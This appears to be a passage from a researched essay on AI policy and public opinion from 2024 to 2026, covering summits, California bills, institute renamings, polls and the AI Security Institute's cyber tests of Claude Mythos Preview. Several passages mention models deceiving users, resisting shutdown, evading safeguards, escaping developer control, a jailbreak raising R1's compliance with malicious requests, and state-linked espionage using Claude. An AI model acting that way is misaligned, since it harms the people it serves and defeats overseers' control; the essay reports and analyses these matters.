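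The reply answers the charge about what the documents contained better than the charge about who had influence. The new reporting duties and testing plans were mostly about frontier models, which is where the companies and the published warnings had directed attention. There was some reason for this focus, because governments already had laws and agencies for discrimination and employment but had almost no way to examine a frontier model, and so could not check what the companies told them. Sunak announced in a speech on 26 October, the week before the summit, that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, where the government's own staff would test the most capable models.

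## 2024 to 2025: governments turn from safety to competition

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. By June 2025 both governments had dropped the word "safety" from the institutes' names. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, so a lack of progress can't explain the change. Governments wrote about capability mainly as a hazard to be measured in 2024, but in 2025 the American government, and to a lesser degree the British one, wrote about it more as an asset that countries compete for.

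### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer ministerial statement on the second. Both texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not listed in either text.

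The ministers assumed that frontier models might have capabilities that could cause severe harm, and that testers could define and measure them. A model might, they said, meaningfully help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish their own thresholds.

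In these passages, the ministers presented AI capability as a hazard. Elsewhere in the statement, they praised what AI could do for healthcare, education, manufacturing and public services, and gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. Britain had called its earlier meeting the AI Safety Summit, while this one was called the AI Seoul Summit. The emphasis had therefore begun to change before the British and American elections of 2024.

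### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), be able to turn off the models they controlled. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist whose start-up had raised $230 million, also opposed it, arguing that it would harm American innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause such harms, for example by shutting down the electric grid, and that large models could make this easier.

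Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using cost and computing as the measure of danger. He argued that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed only at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules that considered where companies used AI and followed evidence about how capabilities were developing.

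Newsom thus treated capability as both a hazard and an asset. He was right that the computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, but that is a reason to extend the law to dangerous small models and a poor reason to exempt large ones. His preference for regulating high-risk uses has a bigger weakness. If a chatbot can explain how to make a pathogen, the user decides what to do with the answer, whatever setting the company intended the chatbot for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that nobody could enforce restrictions on use against users, let alone against the AI systems themselves, and that the law had to make development safe.

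### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI had previewed o1, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek had said that the computing for the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and staff. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

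DeepSeek's release of R1 was good evidence that the American lead was short, but weaker evidence that China was ahead, since R1 had roughly caught up with a model that Americans had already built. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's low cost fitted an existing trend of falling prices, and that the United States should tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei had an interest in that conclusion.

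R1 could equally have strengthened the case for safety policy. Once a company publishes a model for download, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. In September 2025, American government testers reported that a newer version of R1 had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. The Department of Commerce presented the results mostly as a reason to prefer American products.

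### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories called the rapid development of AI a major paradigm shift. They treated AI capability mainly as an asset that countries should share, and their priorities were wide access, open models, jobs, energy use and sustainable growth. They endorsed safety in general terms and noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits, but the only risk they expressly promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. The statement included none of the thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring to France.

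Business Standard reported that 58 countries, including China, signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained of a lack of "practical clarity", and Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, took this as a hint that the government wanted innovation without regulation. But a British spokesperson had also complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, which suggests that Britain wanted it to cover some dangers more fully.

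J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He assumed that AI would be powerful enough to start a new industrial revolution, but promised that it would never replace human beings. He treated AI capability as an asset for America but a danger in the hands of authoritarian governments, which he accused of using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He ended by conceding that not every safety concern goes away, but argued that leaders must now focus on the opportunity, according to a lightly edited version of the speech in lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025).

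The speech widened a rift over AI that the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described as three-way. American business welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a much-needed change from earlier summits' focus on safety. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members stand to gain from lighter rules. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe.

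Vance's best argument was that large companies often ask for regulation, so leaders should ask whether a safety rule protects the public or the company. The heads of the leading AI firms had signed warnings and proposed licences in 2023. Supporters could add that each year of delay loses benefits in medicine and other fields, and that restraint by democracies would leave the lead to less scrupulous governments. But the argument about large companies is only about their motives, and a firm can profit from a rule against a real danger. In California, most of the big companies had also fought the safety rule.

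Opponents of the turn pointed to the speed of AI progress. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and said that AI systems might match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. If he was even roughly right, governments that waited for harm before regulating would be writing rules for models several generations old. A race also gives every participant a reason to skip time-consuming tests. This argument is strongest for irreversible harms, since governments can repair other harms after seeing them. It also relies on forecasts by people who sell AI, although Amodei was calling for more scrutiny of his own industry.

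### New names for the institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, along with a partnership with Anthropic and a new team to study criminal misuse. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. His Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had described the original institute as working on "advanced AI safety for the public interest", according to SC Magazine UK.

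Kyle's account of capability was more alarming than the press release suggests. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, addressed to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) reported a clear upward trend over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, a milder statement of the worry about loss of control. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) presented nearly the same risks to Parliament as something to be controlled if AI was to bring prosperity. The British government therefore still treated capability as a hazard, and made mitigating it part of its plan for growth.

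The United States went further on 3 June 2025, when the Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the task of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It was also asked to compare American models with those of rivals, which treats capability as something like a measure of national standing.

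### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In it, the White House argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It expected AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. It proposed more than 90 federal actions, most of them to remove regulation, speed up data centre construction and export American technology.

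But America's AI Action Plan also said that researchers poorly understand how frontier models work inside, and that the most powerful systems might soon pose new risks through cyberattacks and through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It proposed research on controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The drafters of Biden's order had feared much the same abilities, but the Trump administration dropped that order's reporting requirement. The administration assumed that AI capability was large and growing, and treated it chiefly as an asset, with a few hazards that government experts could handle.

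### How officials read GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between versions of the model made it seem worse than it was. Some people also missed its predecessor's warmer manner.

Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He described them as predictions that the leading model would improve itself, outpace the others and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the latest models had clustered around similar test scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Sacks welcomed what he called strong improvement, but thought fears of mass unemployment were as overblown as fears of artificial general intelligence.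 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent general intelligence had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

METR's measurements allow a check. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4, whose time horizon was 3.5 minutes. If horizons double every *d* days, the expected horizon for GPT-5 is

3.5 × 2^(877/*d*) minutes

METR's original doubling time of seven months (about 213 days) would put GPT-5 at about one hour, and its later estimate of 131 days would put it at about six. GPT-5 measured 214 minutes, with a margin of error that includes six hours but not one, so it was well ahead of the older trend and consistent with the faster one. The calculation is crude because it starts from a single model, which may itself have been above or below the trend, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

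Sacks was partly right. No company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, so anyone who had forecast a runaway leader by then was wrong. But his evidence concerned the gaps between companies, which give little indication of how fast they were all advancing. Five firms can stay level while each doubles its models' horizon every few months. Krishnan's claim was harder to defend, because one disappointing launch is not enough to determine when general intelligence will arrive. Many users had also judged GPT-5 by its conversation, where improvements are harder to notice than in long technical tasks.

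### The Senate and California push back

Not all American politicians supported this shift. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and that China had only one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

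The senators agreed less about AI than the margin suggests. Some wanted to protect children online, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Republican governors disliked losing power to Washington. After a compromise collapsed, senators also had little reason to vote with the losing side. The vote shows that the argument for competing with China did not outweigh these concerns, but it is little evidence of how senators judged the danger of frontier models. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

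In California, a group led by Li and two other scholars reported to Newsom in June that the evidence of serious risks from frontier models had grown since he vetoed SB 1047. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
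| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown and outside audits | Both required | Neither required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

SB 53 used the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. He seems to have changed his mind more about what to require of developers than about how to identify dangerous models. Disclosure burdens a company much less than a ban on release, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law still treats capability as a hazard, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

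### What members of Congress have said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal study published online, tried to assess from public statements how well individual politicians understand AI, which documents and votes don't show. Its author used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for what each member of Congress had said about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the statements for how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much concern about human extinction they expressed, and how far competition with China drove their views. The author compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

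Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and the 21 people named are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. The author describes six of the ten Republicans, but only one of the ten Democrats, as thinking mainly about a race with China and little about safety. Most members of both parties who spoke about AI mentioned China. Three of the members most concerned with safety have technical backgrounds, including Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s.

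These results are more useful as leads than as measurements. The author checked many quotations and found few errors, and anyone can look up what a named member said. The scores are much less reliable. Nobody compared them systematically with ratings by people, and the author calls them noisy. GPT-4o's score for each member was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave equal probability to 30 and 90, the member received 60, which matched neither reading of the statements. The finding that the members most worried about extinction are mostly Democrats comes from a chart that the author admits looks mostly like noise. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a politician may understand AI well and see no advantage in discussing it. Politicians who do express concern may still vote against every bill.

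### Briefings for British lawmakers

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, gave to British lawmakers and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. Members of the British or devolved parliaments attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the rest. Many lawmakers were unfamiliar with the subject and were very surprised to learn that models can deceive users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed them to. Party affiliation made less difference to the meetings than a background in computing or experience of problems such as climate change.

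By February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", though staff and some members of Parliament had warned that nobody would. This account comes from García Martínez, who leads the campaign for ControlAI and so has an interest in its success. The lawmakers who accepted an invitation may also have been more curious about AI than their colleagues.

The campaign's evaluators were not independent either. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that ControlAI staff helped to found. They count 125 signatories by May 2026, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Of the lawmakers who met with the campaign and had not already supported it, about 48% then signed. The evaluators conclude that ControlAI recruited supporters at or near the fastest rate among the British campaigns they compared.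 By their own figures, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about 12 months, while ControlAI took 16 months to sign up 93 members of both Houses. However, ControlAI started with no contacts and a much less familiar issue.

Signing the statement, like agreeing in the 2023 polls, is weak evidence that someone thinks extinction is likely. The statement cites the experts' call to treat the risk as a global priority, praises specialised AI, calls superintelligence a threat to security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but does not mention a ban. The campaign mostly reached people outside government. The evaluators found records of 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters over roughly the same period, compared with about one with ControlAI, though ministers have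 reasons to meet companies.

### Why governments turned

A change of government explains the timing in the United States well. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and the markets reacted a week later, so R1 cannot have caused the decision. Changes of government explain less elsewhere. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, then delayed the rules. Emmanuel Macron was president of France before and after the shift to competition. California rejected one safety bill and adopted another under the same governor.

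Competition with China explains more of the content. The Action Plan treats AI as a race, and many members of Congress described it the same way. In May 2025 Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that an American pause might only let China get ahead. But the rivalry was older than the turn. Biden had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and still made companies report on their frontier models, which shows that a government can pursue both competition and safety. R1 made the race vivid and gave opponents of regulation a better argument, but officials did not have to interpret it that way. Britain and France were also competing for investment and growth, and American companies mattered as much to them as Chinese ones.

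The harms forecast in 2023 had not occurred, which made the turn easier to defend. By early 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots and no catastrophe had followed. Newsom had asked for more evidence before regulating, and Sacks cited failed predictions. But Sacks wrote more than six months after the policy had changed, so his argument looks more like a justification than a cause. Tests still gave reason for concern, and Kyle reported rising capabilities in the same month he renamed the institute. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to its newest model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions in July. In November Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against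 about 30 organisations, and that the group had breached a few of them.

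## 2024 to 2025: public use grows while concern levels off

While governments were turning towards competition, many more people began using AI. The share of American adults who had tried ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Over about the same period, the length of technical tasks that frontier models could complete half the time grew from a few minutes to more than three hours. Public concern stayed level on Pew's question about excitement and concern, and fell in another annual American survey. These results don't fit the idea that people become more alarmed as AI becomes more capable.

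### The Bentley-Gallup survey

Bentley University and the polling company Gallup survey Americans every year about business and society. Since 2023 they have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Members of a probability panel answer online. The figures below come from Bentley-Gallup (2025), Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Bentley-Gallup's announcement of the first results.

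| | May 2023 | April–May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 5,458 | 5,835 | 3,007 |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| More good than harm | about 10% | 13% | 12% |
| Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% |

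The margins of error for 2023 and 2024 combine to 2.8 points, so chance does not plausibly explain a 9-point fall. Most of those 9 points went to the middle answer, so Gallup (2025) describes Americans as increasingly neutral about AI. But the whole fall happened between 2023 and 2024, and answers to this question barely changed the following year.

It is hard to know whether the 40% in the 2023 survey was unusually high, because there is no Bentley-Gallup figure from before ChatGPT. The survey took place between 8 and 15 May, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, which may have temporarily raised concern. But Monmouth had found 41% on a similar question that January, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and Pew's measure also rose in 2023 and never came back down.

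Trust in how businesses use AI rose later, by 8 points between 2024 and 2025, and the reason may have little to do with AI. In the same surveys, the share of Americans who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives rose from 55% in 2022 to 65% in 2025. Some people may have trusted companies more with AI because they had come to view companies more favorably in general. In 2025, 69% still had little or no trust in how businesses use AI.

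Adults under 30 became more negative about AI between 2023 and 2025, while older adults became less negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 30% of adults under 30 saw more harm than good in AI in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. If they make up about a fifth of American adults, the share among people aged 30 and over must have fallen from roughly 42% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. Young adults were therefore less negative than older adults in 2023 and more negative in 2025.

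### Worsening expectations in 2025

YouGov's polls, by contrast, show concern rising. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society was 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% at the end of June (YouGov, 2025). The June poll surveyed 1,112 adult citizens and had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the earlier polls were of similar size, the margin of error on the difference between two polls is just under 6 points, so the 7-point rise since March is probably real and the 13-point rise since December almost certainly is. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which may make the percentages too high or too low, but the error would be similar in each poll.

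The two series conflict less than they seem, partly because they cover different months. The fall Gallup recorded was over by May 2024, before the rise in YouGov's polls began. Gallup also asks only once a year, so its results would show no change if perceived harm dipped after May 2024 and recovered by May 2025. Nearly half of the rise in YouGov's polls came between April and the end of June 2025, and much of that may have happened after Gallup finished its interviews on 12 May.

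The questions also differ, since Gallup asks about the effects AI has now and YouGov asks about its future effects. Someone who finds today's chatbots fairly harmless may still expect their successors to damage society. In Gallup's survey 57% chose the middle answer, "equal amounts", while only 16% of YouGov's respondents expected an effect that was neither positive nor negative. A person who leans slightly towards pessimism can choose "equal" in one poll and "somewhat negative" in the other. GovAI's review of earlier polls, *What does the public think about AI?*, also found mixed evidence on the direction of opinion, with results that varied between surveys.

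The simplest account that fits both polls is that perceived harm fell after spring 2023, stayed lower for about a year, and began to rise again in the first half of 2025, perhaps first among young people. This reading is tentative because the polls asked different questions and used different kinds of sample.

Researchers led by Rutgers University in New Jersey began a third series, the National AI Opinion Monitor, in late 2024 with a survey of 4,767 people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 19% were angry about AI at that time. The monitor records worry, anger and confidence separately, so a respondent can report all three, which Pew's question does not allow. But it has no data from before late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

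### Whether familiarity reduces fear

A common explanation for the levelling-off is that people got used to AI. In Slovic's terms, a chatbot people use every day is less "unknown" than one they have only read about, so it may also be less frightening.

Polls that compare AI users with other people seem at first to support this. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 32% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly. Of these, 51% expected AI to affect society positively and 27% negatively. The figures for the whole sample imply that about 14% of everyone else expected a positive effect and 56% a negative one.

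The difference nearly disappears when the question is about worry. In the Rutgers survey of summer 2026, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Frequent users seem to expect more good from AI but worry about it almost as much. That fits poorly with the affect heuristic, which predicts that they would also worry less. But the comparison is loose, because the two surveys were a year apart and defined users differently.

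In 2024, people who called themselves more knowledgeable about AI were also generally less concerned about its effects, according to Gallup. Yet among the 9% who said they were extremely knowledgeable, 31% thought AI did more harm than good, the same share as in the whole sample. More of them thought it did more good than harm (22%, compared with 13% overall), so fewer chose the middle answer. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so these ratings may reflect their confidence more than what they know.

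None of these comparisons can show that using AI changes people's views, because people choose whether to use it, and those who already like AI are more likely to try it and keep using it. Angrisani, Casanova and Fast, in *PNAS Nexus*, surveyed a probability panel of 12,224 Americans in two waves a year apart. Use of language models was more common among men, younger adults, graduates, people with higher incomes, people in analytical jobs and people who scored above the median on openness to experience. Many of these gaps were widening. Someone who is open to new experiences may be quicker to use chatbots and also worry less about new technology, even if neither causes the other.

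Pollsters can deal with part of this problem by questioning the same people before and after they start using AI. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI does not do this. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), which combines 9,172 respondents from the tracker's 2023 and 2024 surveys, therefore had to match respondents in one year with similar respondents in the other. Matched people can still differ in ways the surveys did not record.

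Danish researchers asked the same 5,899 adults in central Denmark whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks, first in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. By 2024, a fifth of them had tried ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of those who later tried it thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of those who didn't. So a large part of the difference in opinion between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT's release.

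Trying ChatGPT may still have had some effect. Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then tried it came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. A clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. Among people who already had an opinion in 2022, the researchers found no sign that using ChatGPT made it more positive or negative. The share of the whole group who saw mainly risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Users also became more sceptical, though less so than non-users.

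The Danish results are limited because half the participants had diabetes, most were middle-aged or older, and the question was only about healthcare. The researchers also did not decide who would try ChatGPT, so something else, such as reading enthusiastic articles about AI in 2023, could have led people both to try it and to become more positive. The results are still better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users at a single point in time. They suggest that use helps undecided people form a favourable view but does little to reassure the worried.

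Trends in whole populations also count against a strong calming effect. *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* compares about 3,100 American users of a volunteer disease-tracking platform in May 2023 with a similar number in November 2025. The share who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 26.5% to 42.9%, but comfort with AI-led primary care and AI therapy hardly changed. The one small change was a 4-point rise in the share who thought AI could diagnose better. In Switzerland, acceptance of AI fell between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, according to *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares about 1,500 adults at each date.

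### Experts and the public

AI experts are far more familiar with AI than most people. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared Pew's August 2024 survey of the public with answers from 1,013 experts living in the United States. The experts had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

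| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| … about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
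| … about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| … about bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts were less concerned than the public and more impressed by AI's abilities. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 51% of experts thought AI would drive passengers better than people do, compared with 19% of the public. The public's greater concern therefore doesn't come from a higher opinion of what AI can do. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge danger by capability, which predicts that the experts would be more worried.

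Self-selection is a problem here too, since people rarely build a career on a technology they dislike. The experts also had more to gain, with three-quarters expecting AI to benefit them personally. Nearly all of them (98%) had used chatbots, and 61% of those users had found them very or extremely helpful. Pew Research Center found that a third of the public had used one, and 33% of those users said the same. Experts' views also varied by gender and workplace. Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies.

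The results describe only the experts who replied, and Pew could not weight their answers because nobody has reliable figures for the whole profession. The specific concerns Pew compared also left out loss of control and extinction, so the survey does not show that experts are unworried about far more capable AI. Experts and the public nearly agreed on regulation, with 56% of experts and about six in ten of the public more worried that the government would do too little than too much.

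### Exposure and concern in 25 countries

Pew asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 34% who were more concerned than excited, 42% who were equally both and 16% who were more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Most of the evidence about trends comes from American polls, and therefore from one of the most worried countries in the survey.

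People in richer countries were more likely to have heard "a lot" about AI. The correlation between income per person and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between the share who had heard a lot and the share who were mainly concerned, calculated from Pew's published percentages, was much weaker at 0.36. With only 25 countries, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 13. In Japan, 53% had heard a lot about AI and 28% were mainly concerned, compared with 22% and 48% in Brazil.

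This weak relationship is partly due to people who gave no answer. About a quarter of Indians chose none of the three options, compared with 2% of Americans, which lowers the share of Indians counted as concerned. Among those who chose an option, the correlation falls to about 0.23. Countries with more exposure to AI may worry slightly more, but the evidence is weak, and it does not support the idea that exposure makes a country as a whole less worried.

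Within countries, by contrast, people who have heard more about AI or spend more time online are usually more positive about it. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi report in *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often. Age could explain much of this gap. Greeks under 35 were more than three times as likely as those over 50 to have heard a lot about AI, and 18% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 59% of the older group.

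### Which dangers depend on greater capability

The most common worries were about harms that existing models could cause. In June 2025, 63% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50% about growing dependence on technology and 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better.

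People with these worries had little reason to revise them when a better model came out. A weak model can produce false information, and a stronger one may make fewer mistakes, but people may also check it less. Faked voices were already convincing enough to use in a Senate hearing in May 2023. Bias depends largely on a system's data and where institutions use it. The loss of skills or human company depends mainly on how much people rely on AI, and they can rely on it once it is good enough. This may be one reason overall concern stayed flat while capability grew.

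The threat to jobs depends on AI's capability, because AI can replace a worker only if it can do most of her work. Yet concern about jobs did not rise as AI improved. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country stayed at about three-quarters. In YouGov's, the share of workers who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. About 35% worried about losing their own job or some of their hours, the same as in 2023. Perhaps workers had seen colleagues use chatbots without anyone losing a job, and expected the losses to come elsewhere or later.

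Of the dangers on these lists, extinction depends most on AI becoming more capable, since no 2025 model could have caused it. To worry about extinction, a person has to believe that AI will become far more powerful and that people might fail to control it. In June 2025, only 16% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, about a quarter of the share who were very concerned about deepfakes.

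## 2026: governments respond to models that can attack computer systems

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan both warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they were mainly concerned with future models. In April 2026 officials were able to test a model with these capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and declined to release it to the public. According to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could find more hidden software flaws, and find them faster, than any existing tool or human effort. The company worked with the US government to give a small group of vetted companies access to the model for defensive use, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

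### What the AI Security Institute measured

A company can profit from describing its product as too powerful to sell, so an independent test was valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve something hidden there. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

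These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires many steps in sequence. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office computing part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

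Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The institute tested a newer version of the model in May, and Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good versions, each with a success rate of about 45%, would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed it.

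The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Its testers had told the model to attack, so the results are not evidence that it would do so unprompted.

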